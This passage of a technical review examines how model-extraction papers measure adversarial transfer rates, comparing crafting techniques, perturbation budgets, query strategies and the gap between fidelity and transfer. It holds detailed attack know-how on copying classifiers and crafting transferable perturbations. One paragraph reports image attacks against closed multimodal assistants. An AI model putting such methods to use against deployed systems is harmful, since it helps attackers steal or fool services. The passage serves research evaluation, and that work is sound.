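As part of their evaluation, Beetham and colleagues ran both FGSM and PGD at 3/255 on each of four copies of one CIFAR-10 classifier. Each copy was made by a different extraction method, two of them versions of their own. The first row of figures below shows how much each copy's untargeted transfer rate rose when the attack changed from FGSM to PGD. The other two rows show the gap between the best and worst extraction methods.

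| Difference in transfer rate | Target returns probabilities | Target returns labels only |
|---|---|---|
| PGD instead of FGSM, same copy | 26 to 29 points | 15 to 24 points |
| Best against worst extraction method, under FGSM | 7 points | 11 points |
| Best against worst extraction method, under PGD | 10 points | 18 points |

The technique clearly mattered more when the target returned probabilities, but the two effects overlap when it returned only labels. This experiment therefore supports the claim that technique can matter more than extraction method, though it covered only one target and one perturbation size, and compared a weak technique with a much stronger one. The extraction method can also matter a good deal. *Black-Box Dissector* fixed the technique, perturbation size and target, and the best and worst of four extraction methods were 19 points apart when the substitute shared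 the target's architecture.

Switching between FGSM and PGD hardly changed the ranking of the four methods in Beetham and colleagues' experiment. With labels only, the order stayed the same. With probabilities, only the bottom two swapped places, and they were less than one point apart under either technique. A change of technique can therefore raise every score by 20 points or more and still leave the order within a study almost intact. But the change distorts comparisons between studies when one extraction method is scored with FGSM and another with PGD.

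A large perturbation can hide differences between methods within a study. Beetham and colleagues chose 3/255 over the usual 8/255 to keep those differences visible, because the success rate reached 100% at higher values.

A very small perturbation causes the opposite problem. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues measured transfer with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a model's answer. Transfer rates were between 0% and 16%. They suspect that the perturbations were too small to transfer, which is plausible because an image that only just crosses the copy's decision boundary may well not cross the target's. They did not repeat the test with a stronger technique, so poor copies could also explain the low rates.

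### Declining to compare

When they compared their own attacks with earlier ones on CIFAR-10, Oliynyk and colleagues left transfer out of *Attackers Can Do Better* altogether because "the scores would simply be incomparable". They used accuracy and fidelity instead, and grouped the attacks by query budget, data and type of output. Even so, they often found no earlier attack that matched one of theirs, and had to compare it with attacks that assumed a stronger attacker. (The March paper and the August review share three authors, so their agreement about transfer rates is not independent support.)

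Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) are just as cautious, for other reasons. In *SoK*, they reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit the explanations a model gives for its answers, 13 of them on extraction. They decline to rank extraction methods across papers because the studies vary several things at once, including the detail of the target's outputs, the attacker's data, the substitute's architecture and how queries are chosen. Their argument doesn't involve transfer rates, since these studies mostly report accuracy, fidelity and the number of queries. Agreeing on how to measure transfer would therefore remove only one of the obstacles to ranking extraction attacks.

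Some researchers deal with the problem by rerunning competing attacks themselves. Beetham and colleagues reran an earlier method against their own target and got a copy with 79.61% accuracy, whereas the method's original paper reported 85.92%. The figures differ by about six points even though both are for CIFAR-10 and accuracy has an agreed definition. Jindal and colleagues instead copied a competing method's transfer figure from its original paper, which takes less work but leaves such differences in the comparison.

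### Why no standard arose

One documented reason extraction studies differ is that researchers extract models for different purposes, and a setting that suits one purpose may not suit another. In *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, Oliynyk and colleagues left out papers that use an existing extraction attack only as a step towards adversarial examples, much as the later review excluded those that measure only transfer. Papers are hard to classify by purpose, however. Beetham and colleagues kept the method of Zhang, Li and colleagues out of their transfer comparison because its aim was to attack the target rather than to copy it well, yet the August review counts the same paper among its 47 extraction papers. Khaled asked whether a copy of a model trained to resist adversarial examples inherits some of that resistance.

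The work is also split between research communities. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that researchers who study adversarial examples have shared benchmarks, strong standard attacks and studies of how attacks fail, while extraction researchers have no equivalent. Terminology varies too, and the 2023 survey found five other names in use for fidelity, including "agreement" and "similarity".

One group of authors has also changed its definition of transfer. In the 2023 survey, an example transfers when both models labelled the original image correctly and the altered image changes both answers. The formula in the August 2025 review no longer requires the original labels to be correct.

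Authors probably copy their settings from whichever earlier attack they want to beat, because a new attack has to be tested in the same way to be compared with it. This is an inference, but Jindal and colleagues give this reason for using PGD at 8/255. The same habit may explain why *PRADA* and *ActiveThief* both used FGSM at 0.25, a value that Papernot and colleagues had tested earlier. It would produce small groups of papers with matching settings, as in the table, but no standard for the whole field.

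## Transfer rates reported in extraction experiments

Some researchers have attacked one target with several extraction methods, crafting the adversarial examples the same way each time. Their results show whether transfer rate and fidelity rank the copies in the same order. The experiments below date from 2016 to 2023. The earliest are mainly of historical interest because their targets were digit classifiers that misclassified 5% to 8% of ordinary images, but later papers reused many of their settings.

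### Hosted digit classifiers in 2016

Papernot and colleagues doubled their set of queries in each training round, so ten rounds would turn 100 images into 102,400 queries. They added two refinements, mainly to get more out of each query. One reverses the direction of λ, the step that turns an old image into a new one, every τ rounds, so that the step in round ρ is

$$\lambda_\rho = \lambda\cdot(-1)^{\lfloor \rho/\tau\rfloor}$$

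They suspected that repeated steps in one direction push pixel values beyond pure black or white, where the program clips them. The other refinement lets the set double for only the first σ rounds, then shifts κ randomly chosen images per round. Starting from $n$ images, the total after ρ rounds is $n2^{\sigma}+\kappa(\rho-\sigma)$ queries. With $n=100$, σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds (ρ = 10) need only 3,600 queries.

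Papernot and colleagues attacked two digit classifiers that Amazon and Google had trained automatically on MNIST images the team uploaded. Both were about 92% accurate. The team used only the labels the classifiers returned, although Amazon's service also returned probabilities. They trained two kinds of substitute, a neural network and a logistic regression (a linear model), and crafted FGSM examples at ε = 0.3 from 10,000 test images. Their transfer rate is the target's error rate on all of those examples, whether or not they fooled the substitute.

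| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

Amazon's documentation showed that its model was a logistic regression, which probably explains why the linear substitute did so well after 800 queries. On Google's model, the better substitute changes from row to row. Rates this close to 100% make it hard to tell substitutes apart, and about eight percentage points of each rate could come from inputs that the target misclassified before they were altered.

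The two attacks on MetaMind's classifier had transfer rates of 84.24%, with up to 9,600 queries, and 78.72%, with up to 6,400. Both used the same technique, ε and counting rule. The errors were concentrated in a few classes. At ε = 0.25, the target classified 89% of the altered 3s as 8s, and as ε grew, it labelled most images 4 or 8.

The team ran most of its sweep over ε on its own digit classifier to avoid sending MetaMind too many queries. Substitutes with the same architecture as that classifier had a transfer rate of about 22% at ε = 0.25, 76% at 0.4 and 85% at 0.5. The team advised against going above 0.4 because further gains were small and people would notice the changes. A large ε can also hide a difference between extraction methods. When the team gathered queries with a step of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the substitute's transfer rate was about half as high at ε = 0.25 (10.82% against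 22.35%) but nearly the same at ε = 0.5 (82.07% against 85.22%).

Their traffic-sign transfer rates, between 64% and 69% at ε = 0.3, use a different scale for ε. The team divided the pixel values by their standard deviation before training, so ε = 0.3 probably means 0.3 standard deviations, a smaller change than it looks.

### Better queries and matching architectures

In *PRADA*, named after the extraction-attack detector they proposed in it, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) reran the 2016 attack alongside new ones. They attacked ten digit classifiers, which had an average accuracy of 98%, and traffic-sign classifiers, which averaged 95%. The attacker knew the target's architecture, started with ten images per class and sent slightly over 100,000 queries in all.

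They crafted adversarial examples from the attacker's starting images instead of the test set, so a digit experiment used 100 images. For targeted attacks, they made nine versions of each image, each aimed at a different wrong label. The perturbation budget was 64/255, or about 0.25, but they had also rescaled pixels to run from −1 to 1, and they do not specify which scale the budget refers to. It almost certainly refers to the usual 0-to-1 scale, which makes it about 0.5 on the rescaled pixels. Their altered digits were an average Euclidean distance of 8.5 to 10.3 from the originals, and if no pixel in a 784-pixel image changed by more than 0.25, that distance could be at most 28 × 0.25 = 7.

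Most of the transfer rates in *PRADA* come from iterative versions of FGSM, which take several small steps, although Oliynyk and colleagues list its crafting technique as FGSM. When untargeted examples were made on the 2016 attack's copy of a digit classifier, FGSM examples transferred to the original 24.4% of the time and iterative ones 57.4%. Targeted examples, which aim for a chosen wrong label, transferred 8.3% and 12.2% of the time, respectively. Random alterations within the same size limit fooled the original 7.5% of the time and produced the chosen wrong label 1.0% of the time.

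For their new attacks, Juuti and colleagues chose the substitute's learning rate and training time by testing many combinations on held-out images, and they also changed the queries. The 2016 attack moves each image away from its current label, usually towards the nearest other class, so later queries tend to repeat earlier ones. The main new method instead moves each image towards a randomly chosen class. Another new method does not use the substitute and randomly shifts the brightness or colour of the whole image. Juuti and colleagues also tested an older attack by Tramèr and colleagues, which starts from random noise and searches for points near the decision boundary.

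| Target | How the attack chooses queries | Fidelity | Targeted transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Random noise, then boundary search | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| Digits | 2016 method | 95.1% | 10.6% |
| Digits | Steps towards random classes | 97.9% | 39.3% |
| Traffic signs | Random noise, then boundary search | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Traffic signs | 2016 method | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Traffic signs | Steps towards random classes | 47.6% | 84.8% |
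| Traffic signs | Random colour shifts | 62.5% | 27.5% |

(Fidelity in this table is an F-score averaged over the classes, which gives rare signs as much weight as common ones.)

On digits, the attacks rank the same by fidelity and by transfer, although a gain of less than three points in fidelity came with almost four times as much transfer. On traffic signs, the rankings differ. The colour-shift copy agreed with the target most often on ordinary images, but its adversarial examples transferred less than those from the 2016 method, whose fidelity was only 16.9%. A likely reason is that the other two methods create queries by following the substitute's gradient, much as an attacker creates adversarial examples. Their copies therefore learn how the target responds to such changes, while colour shifts look more like ordinary variation in lighting.

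The team also tested what happens when the attacker guesses the target's architecture wrong. They trained digit classifiers with one to five layers and copied each with all five architectures. In 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs, untargeted transfer was lower than for the matching pair. For example, a three-layer copy of the three-layer target had a transfer rate of 78.4%, and a one-layer copy's rate was 85% lower. However, copies more complex than the target usually had fidelity at least as high as a matching copy, meaning they agreed with the target at least as often. An attacker who is unsure of the architecture and picks a large substitute may therefore get higher fidelity but less transfer.

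### What an exact copy should score

Jagielski and colleagues avoided ordinary training for most of the copy and calculated the target's weights from its answers. Their targets had one hidden layer and produced output scores of the form

$$O(x)=A^{(1)}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(A^{(0)}x+B^{(0)}\big)+B^{(1)}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the attacker moves an input along a straight line, the scores change at a constant rate until one hidden unit switches on or off, and there the slope changes abruptly. The attacker locates these kinks and compares the slopes on either side, which gives the ratios between the weights leading into that unit. Further queries determine the signs, and solving a set of linear equations gives the output layer. In larger networks, rare numerical errors spoiled parts of the result, so the team kept most of the recovered first layer and trained the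 remaining values.

For digit classifiers with 50,000 to 400,000 parameters, this took about 600,000 to 4.8 million queries. The copies agreed with their targets on 99.31% to 100% of test images. The team then ran 20 steps of PGD on the copies, with ε = 0.1 for digits and 0.03 for CIFAR-10 photographs, and every adversarial example transferred. The method requires the target's raw scores at 64-bit precision, so a service can defeat it by returning only labels. It also doesn't extend easily to deeper networks. The later attacks in this section copy deep photograph classifiers, and they return to training a substitute.

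The 100% rate is necessary because if $\hat f(x)=f(x)$ for every input, any image that fools the copy also fools the target, whatever the technique or the value of ε. A sound measure of similarity should therefore give an exact copy the highest possible score. The filtered rate always does this because it counts only examples that fooled the substitute. If all altered images are counted, an exact copy scores only the target's white-box success rate, which may be well below 100%.

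A copy can also reach 100% transfer without being exact. The largest network that Jagielski and colleagues recovered had a fidelity of 99.31% and the same transfer rate as the perfect copies. *PRADA* reports a more extreme case in a separate comparison of five ways to choose queries for the traffic-sign target. Untargeted transfer at that ε barely differed between the copies (100% for four and 98.4% for the fifth), although their fidelity ranged from 26% to 64%. The copy with the lowest transfer had the highest fidelity.

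### Attacks with artificial images or labels alone

By 2023, researchers were copying photograph classifiers under harder conditions. Beetham and colleagues assumed an attacker with no real images, who trains a generator to invent them. Their method, Dual Student, trains two substitutes at once. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are their outputs and $T$ is the target's, then

$$\|S_1(x)-S_2(x)\|\le\|S_1(x)-T(x)\|+\|S_2(x)-T(x)\|$$

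so whenever the substitutes disagree about an image, at least one of them differs from the target. The generator looks for such images, the target labels them, and both substitutes learn from the answers. This requires only the substitutes' gradients. An earlier method, DFME, has to estimate the target's gradient with extra queries. Another, DFMS, trains its generator on artificial pictures of coloured shapes and steers it towards an even mix of classes.

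The target was a ResNet-34 with 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the substitutes were ResNet-18s, and the attacker sent 20 million queries. The table gives untargeted transfer rates for PGD at ε = 3/255.

| Extraction method | Accuracy, probabilities | Transfer, probabilities | Accuracy, labels only | Transfer, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 88.10% | 83.59% | 68.40% | 54.71% |
| Dual Student | 91.34% | 91.04% | 78.72% | 62.21% |
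| DFMS | 88.51% | 81.97% | 79.61% | 72.40% |
| DFMS, then Dual Student | 89.38% | 81.04% | 85.06% | 73.08% |

With labels only, accuracy and transfer rank the four methods identically, but the gaps don't correspond. Dual Student and DFMS are less than a point apart in accuracy and ten points apart in transfer. Refining DFMS with Dual Student then adds more than five points of accuracy and less than one of transfer. With probabilities, Dual Student leads on both scores, but the method with the second-best accuracy has the lowest transfer rate. (The accuracy given for Dual Student is for both substitutes combined, while the transfer rate uses only the more accurate one.)

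Beetham and colleagues also included two baselines that many extraction papers lack. One was a model trained on the target's own training data without any queries. Its PGD examples fooled the target 55.01% of the time, slightly more often than those from the label-only DFME copy, which used twenty million queries. However, an attacker in this setting doesn't have the target's training data.

The other baseline used adversarial examples crafted directly on the target. With PGD, these succeeded 96.78% of the time, more often than those from any copy. With FGSM, they succeeded 45.00% of the time, while examples from the Dual Student copy trained on probabilities reached 62.35%. An exact copy would also have scored 45.00%, so the FGSM figures here don't measure closeness to the target. Beetham and colleagues suggest that the target's gradient is noisier than the copies' and that noise more easily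 disrupts a single large step.

Jindal and colleagues trained five substitute networks with different architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet. Their attacker could make 30,000 queries with real photographs and received only labels in return. In each round, they sent the target the photographs on which the five networks were least certain or disagreed most. After using all the queries, they trained the networks further on photographs that all five had confidently given the same label. They then crafted PGD examples at ε = 8/255 on each network separately.

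| Substitute | Best fidelity | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B2 | 87.12% | 54.81% |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.30% | 71.64% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80.62% | 52.41% |
| ResNet-34, same architecture as the target | 75.33% | 97.64% |
| AlexNet | 64.31% | 59.66% |

This is the clearest mismatch between fidelity and transfer among these experiments. The target, query budget, crafting technique and ε are the same, yet the copy with the highest fidelity has the second-lowest transfer rate. Jindal and colleagues conclude that EfficientNet and MobileNet learned the task well but have different boundaries from the target, and so are not valid copies. That conclusion is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce the target's boundaries, but an attacker who wants a free classifier would still choose EfficientNet.

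On the same examples, the target's overall error rate was 99.4% for those from ResNet-34 and 75.57% for those from DenseNet. Both figures are a little higher than these transfer rates, so the count of shared failures must leave out some of the target's errors.

### Typing errors in text

Text has no pixels, so an attack on a text classifier needs another way to limit changes to the input. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) copied classifiers built on BERT, a language model that anyone can download. Two of the targets judged whether reviews were positive or negative, and two sorted news or blog posts by topic. The attacker also started from BERT, queried each target with reviews or news stories from other collections, and received probabilities in return. At first, the attacker made as many queries as there were examples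 in the target's training set, from 7,098 for blog posts to about 520,000 for Yelp reviews. At Google's prices at the time, these queries would have cost between $7.10 and $520.

To make each adversarial example, the researchers used the copy's gradient to find the most influential words in a text, then put a typing error in them, such as a missing letter, two swapped letters or "egg" turned into "agg". The transfer rate was the target's error rate on the altered texts. It was 35.5% for Yelp reviews, 47.5% for news, 48.6% for a second set of reviews and 64.9% for blog posts. The target already mislabelled 14.5% of the second set of reviews before they were altered, so those errors may account for a good part of the 48.6%.

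These attacks on text have no equivalent of ε, the limit on changes to pixel values. Researchers could count altered letters or words, or try to measure how far the meaning has shifted, but these measures can't be converted into one another or into a change in pixel values. A transfer rate of 47.5% for misspelled news stories therefore can't be compared with the same rate for altered photographs.

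Using five times as many queries raised the transfer rate for blog posts from 64.9% to 76.5% and the copy's accuracy from 88.2% to 92.8%. For the second set of reviews, accuracy rose by half a percentage point, but the transfer rate fell by 1.3 percentage points. He et al. attribute the overall gain in transfer to greater fidelity, although they judged the copies by accuracy rather than fidelity.

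### When fidelity and transfer agree

In Papernot and colleagues' experiments, adversarial examples from more accurate copies of a digit classifier tended to transfer better, although the team concluded from three traffic-sign copies that accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated. They copied the digit classifier with nine architectures and crafted FGSM examples at ε = 0.4 on each copy. The three least accurate copies, at 69% to 71%, had the three lowest transfer rates, between 43% and 54%. The most accurate, at 82.81%, had the highest, at 75.74%. The correlation between accuracy and transfer is 0.88 across all nine copies and 0.81 without the most accurate one, which shared the target's architecture. However, transfer fell most when the team removed the layers designed for images, so a poor choice of architecture may have lowered both accuracy and transfer.

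Agreement of this kind seems most likely when some copies are plainly bad, because a copy that has learned almost nothing scores badly on every measure, as the attack that started from random noise did in *PRADA*. Once the copies are reasonably good, architecture can matter more. He et al. copied a news classifier built on the smaller version of BERT. A copy built on the larger version was slightly more accurate than one built on the smaller version (90.7% against 90.5%), but its transfer rate was much lower (37.2% against 47.5%).

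Whether the target returns probabilities or only labels also affects transfer rates more than it affects fidelity or accuracy. When Juuti et al. gave the attacker probabilities instead of labels, fidelity rose by at most three points, but untargeted transfer on digits rose from 48% to 65% with 50 starting images per class and no artificial queries. In text experiments by He et al., copies of targets that returned only labels lost between 0.4 and 2.6 points of accuracy, while the transfer rate fell by 8 to 15 points. This may be because a label shows only which side of a boundary an input lies on, while probabilities also show how the target's confidence changes nearby. Crafting an adversarial example depends on that extra information, which matters little for classifying easy inputs.

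Fidelity on ordinary test inputs and the transfer rate therefore can't substitute for each other. Anyone judging Jindal and colleagues' five copies by transfer rate would have rejected the most faithful one.

### Comparing results between papers

Each of these experiments supports a ranking of its own copies by transfer rate, under the technique and perturbation size it used. The table places the highest untargeted rates from different papers side by side. In the experiments by Jindal and colleagues and by Papernot and colleagues, the target returned only labels.

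| Study | Target and substitute | Queries | Crafting | Examples counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Small digit classifier, recovered weights | 0.6 to 4.8 million | PGD, ε = 0.1 | Not specified | 100% |
| Papernot and colleagues | Google's digit classifier, logistic regression | 2,000 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | All altered test images | 97.72% |
| Jindal and colleagues | ResNet-34 for photographs, same architecture | 30,000 | PGD, ε = 8/255 | Shared failures, denominator unclear | 97.64% |
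| Beetham and colleagues | ResNet-34 for photographs, ResNet-18 | 20 million | PGD, ε = 3/255 | Includes failures on the copy | 91.04% |
| Juuti and colleagues | Digit classifier, same architecture | 102,400 | Iterative FGSM, ε = 0.25 | Attacker's starting images | 87.7% |
| He and colleagues | BERT for blog posts, BERT | About 35,000 | Typing errors, no ε | All altered texts | 76.5% |

(The rate for Juuti and colleagues leaves out their traffic-sign copies, several of which reached 100%.)

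Sorting the table by its last column puts a linear model trained on 2,000 digit queries above a deep network that copied a photograph classifier, but this ranking does not show which extraction method is better.

Transfer rates are hard to compare even between similar experiments. Jindal and colleagues and Beetham and colleagues both copied a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, tested attackers who see only labels, and used PGD. Their best label-only rates are 97.64% and 73.08%, respectively. But Jindal and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by more than twice as much, and their best substitute shared the target's architecture. These two differences could account for the entire gap of about 25 points.

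The main transfer result in Jindal and colleagues' paper has a similar problem. Their attack improved the transfer rate by 21 points over *Black-Box Dissector*, an earlier label-only attack that covers parts of each image to get more information from the labels. The earlier attack's ResNet-34 copy had a fidelity of 82.14% and a transfer rate of 76.63%, while the new one had a lower fidelity, 75.33%, and a transfer rate of 97.64%. The new queries may have captured more information about the target's boundaries, but the earlier rate came from another team's experiment, so differences in the target, the number of PGD steps or the counting rule may also explain the improvement.

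## How the crafting technique and its settings change the transfer rate

Extraction papers rarely try more than a couple of crafting techniques on the same copy, but researchers who study transfer itself routinely compare many. They choose one source model, fix ε, craft examples with each technique and count how many fool a set of other models. Their source models are not copies, but the experiments isolate the effect of crafting.

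The February 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues is the broadest recent example, covering about a hundred techniques. They altered 1,000 photographs in the format of ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes, and set ε to 16/255. Most techniques used ResNet-50 as the source model and took ten steps of 1.6/255. The targets included seven ordinary classifiers, four of them vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The table gives error rates over all altered images.

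| Technique | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | ViT | Average of the seven ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 28.5% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 34.3% |
| Momentum and random resizing (DIM) | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 50.9% |
| Momentum and gradient averaging (VMI-FGSM) | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% | 54.6% |
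| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% | 71.7% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.5% |

Every technique except one-step FGSM fools ResNet-50 almost every time, yet their average transfer rates run from 19.6% to 96.5%. The white-box success rate therefore says very little about transfer here. (The averages in the table leave out ResNet-50. The benchmark's own averages cover the defended targets and also ResNet-50, which favours techniques that do well on the source. They put iterative FGSM less than three points behind FGSM. Without ResNet-50 the gap is seven points.)

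Wang, Zheng and colleagues used seven techniques to craft adversarial examples on one ResNet-50, all at the same ε. Each technique fooled ResNet-50 at least 99.8% of the time, but the average transfer rate to three other classifiers was 6.2% for PGD and 71.9% for OPS. Every model had correctly labelled all 500 original images beforehand, so the targets' existing errors do not explain the difference.

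### How repeated steps overfit the source model

Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of iterative FGSM to overfitting. Just as a model can learn peculiarities of its training data that do not hold elsewhere, a perturbation can overfit to the model whose gradients were used to craft it.

As a simplification, suppose the source model's gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_x L_s(x,y) = c(x) + u_s(x)$$

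Here $c$ is the part shared with other models trained on the same task, and $u_s$ is the part specific to the source. FGSM takes a single crude step that fails on about half the images even on ResNet-50, but its perturbation includes the shared part at full strength.

Iterative FGSM starts in the same direction with a step one tenth as long. At each new point, it steps in the direction that raises the source's loss fastest. That direction often depends on small bends in the source's decision boundary that other models don't share. The source may already mislabel the image after a few steps, but the remaining steps keep raising its loss and depend increasingly on $u_s$.

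Later steps can also undo earlier ones. At ε = 16/255 with ten steps, a pixel changes by the full 16 levels only if all ten steps move it the same way. Seven steps up and three down leave a change of 6.4 levels. An iterative perturbation is therefore usually smaller overall than an FGSM perturbation with the same ε, which probably explains part of its lower transfer rate.

Most remedies keep the loop and change one of its stages. *BlackboxBench* (2023), by Zheng, Yan and colleagues, implements 30 transfer techniques as variations on four stages: transforming the image, computing a gradient, turning the gradient into a direction, and taking the step.

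Momentum changes the direction. It keeps a running sum of past gradients, each scaled to the same total size, and steps along the sign of the sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L_s(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L_s(x_t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

The decay factor μ in momentum iterative FGSM is usually 1, which gives every past gradient equal weight. Gradient components that keep changing sign then cancel out, while persistent ones build up. With μ = 0, the method is plain iterative FGSM. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Yao and Wang, 2024) tried values from 0 to 2 and got the best transfer at 1.0 or 1.2.

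Gradient averaging changes how the attacker computes the gradient. Instead of relying on the current image alone, the attacker adds small random changes $r_i$ to it and averages the gradients at $N$ nearby points:

$$\bar g_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x L_s(x_t + r_i,\,y)$$

A bend in the boundary that exists only close to $x_t$ affects few of the neighbouring points whose gradients are averaged. If the peculiar parts of the gradients were independent, averaging 20 gradients would shrink those parts to about 22% of their original size. VMI-FGSM combines this kind of averaging with momentum. GRA also averages over neighbouring points, and it reduces the update where the gradient's sign flips from one step to the next.

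The averaging takes many times as much computation. More samples help up to a point. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports large gains up to about 15 samples per step for several methods, and in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) the gains for another method mostly levelled off after 13.

Input transformations change the image before the attacker computes the gradient. One of them, DIM, randomly resizes the image and pads it back to its original size, so the perturbation can't depend on the exact position of each pixel. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) varied only the probability of resizing at each step. From an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the transfer rate was 43.9% without resizing and 14.9 points higher when every step used it. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, the gain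 from an ordinary ResNet-18 was 3.9 points when 40% of steps used resizing and 0.5 points when all did. Many extraction studies copy CIFAR-10 classifiers, so the large ImageNet gain is a poor predictor of resizing's effect in those studies.

Jiang and Chen suggest that resizing helps by averaging out noise in the gradient, although it also does some harm by shifting the gradient away from its original direction. If so, resizing is worthwhile only when the gradient is noisy. They found that it reduces transfer from adversarially trained sources, whose gradients contain little noise. The size of the gain also depends on which images are counted. Resizing raised ResNet-50's average transfer rate by 14.6 points over all images, but by 18.0 points over images that the target had labelled correctly before the attack.

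### Number and size of steps

Papers often use ten steps because an early momentum paper did. Zhang and colleagues tested this choice by crafting examples on VGG-16 with 1 to 20 steps at ε = 16/255. Examples from plain iterative FGSM transferred worse as the number of steps grew. A method that runs a few preliminary steps to build up momentum performed best at five steps, while VMI-FGSM kept improving up to 20.

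| Technique | Transfer rate at ten steps | Transfer rate at best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 36.1% | 51.6% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 55.6% | 56.7% |
| VMI-FGSM | 69.5% | 73.8% |

With ten steps, momentum appears to raise the transfer rate by almost 20 points. When each technique uses its best setting, the advantage is about five points. The conventional setting therefore exaggerates the benefit of momentum, even though both techniques use the same number of steps.

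Earlier papers reached different conclusions about extra steps because they used different techniques. *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2021) suggests that its examples begin to overfit after about ten steps. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) combined momentum with random resizing and shifting, and found that going from 10 to 50 steps raised success on undefended models by an average of 6.9%.

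Attacks that aim for a particular answer may need many more steps. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which accept both images and text. With ε fixed, average success rose from 29.0% after 50 steps to 60.0% after 300 and 62.3% after 500. These models are very different from image classifiers, but the figures show that stopping an attack early can make a target look resistant.

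The best number of steps also depends on their size. In a targeted experiment with a limit of 20 levels per pixel, *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports the best results with steps of about 15 levels. Taking more steps reduced transfer when each step was 5 levels, but increased it when the steps were large. The paper's suggested explanation is that small steps settle into a solution that works only on the source models, while large steps keep jumping out of it.

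Zhang and colleagues also tried steps that shrink as the attack proceeds, and their results suggest that a schedule that helps one technique may hurt another. Shrinking the steps exponentially raised the transfer rate of the momentum method from 55.6% to 59.9%. It lowered the rate of PI-FGSM, which passes a pixel's excess change on to its neighbours, from 60.2% to 52.1%.

These settings also affect the transfer rate against deployed systems. Zhang and colleagues sent Google's image-recognition service 100 adversarial examples from each of five techniques. The average success rate was 23.6% with the usual settings, and adjusting them raised it by 11.6 points.

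### Loss function, starting point and several source models

The formulas so far increase the cross-entropy loss, which is computed from the source model's final output. Some techniques instead distort the features computed by an intermediate layer, on the theory that different architectures have more in common there. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, momentum with cross-entropy fooled VGG-16 57.9% of the time. Three methods that attack intermediate features fooled it 61.6% (NAA), 71.2% (FIA) and 94.1% (BFA, a refinement of FIA) of the time. The choice of loss can therefore matter as much as the choice between FGSM and its successors.

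The starting point seems to matter much less. PGD usually starts from a random point within ε of the original image, and iterative FGSM starts from the image itself. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tried both starts with many combinations of other settings and found similar results, with the random start slightly worse in most cases. However, Zhang and colleagues raised the momentum method's transfer rate from 55.6% to 64.4% by preparing the momentum with gradients collected at five random points near the image before the first step.

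An attacker can also craft each example on several source models at once by averaging their outputs or losses, so that the perturbation is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one model. In the 2026 benchmark, the momentum method fooled the four vision transformers an average of 22.8% of the time with ResNet-50 as the only source, and 54.4% of the time with three more convolutional networks added. The transfer rate also depends on how the attacker combines the models. Zhang and colleagues used the momentum method with four source models and got transfer rates between 72.4% and 85.2% from four ways of combining them, with the best results from attacking the models in turn.

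Crafting examples on a group of extracted copies together gives one transfer rate for the whole group, so the rate cannot be used to identify which copy is closest to the target. Jindal and colleagues avoided this problem by crafting examples on each of their five copies separately.

### Saved files, pretrained weights and preprocessing

Crafting programs calculate fractional pixel values, which are rounded to whole levels when saved in an ordinary image file. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend saving adversarial examples as PNG or JPG files before testing them, since a real attacker would usually have to send a file. They do not measure how much saving the examples changes the transfer rate.

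Rounding moves a pixel by at most half a level. That is about 3% of a budget of 16/255, but 17% of the 3/255 that Beetham and colleagues used. Rounding does not change a one-step FGSM example if both ε and the original pixels are whole levels. JPG compression changes the image more, because it discards fine detail and can push pixels beyond ε, so PNG is better for a controlled comparison. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), a paper on tracing generated images to their source, followed good practice by saving all 6,400 altered images as PNG files, recalculating every score from the files and confirming that each image was still within its budget.

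The same model name may also refer to different weights. The software library torchvision has updated its pretrained ResNet weights, and Wang, Ge and colleagues report that the new versions, trained with stronger data augmentation, are more robust. They recommend the updated weights but, again, do not measure the difference. An extraction study can have the same problem if its substitute starts from pretrained weights.

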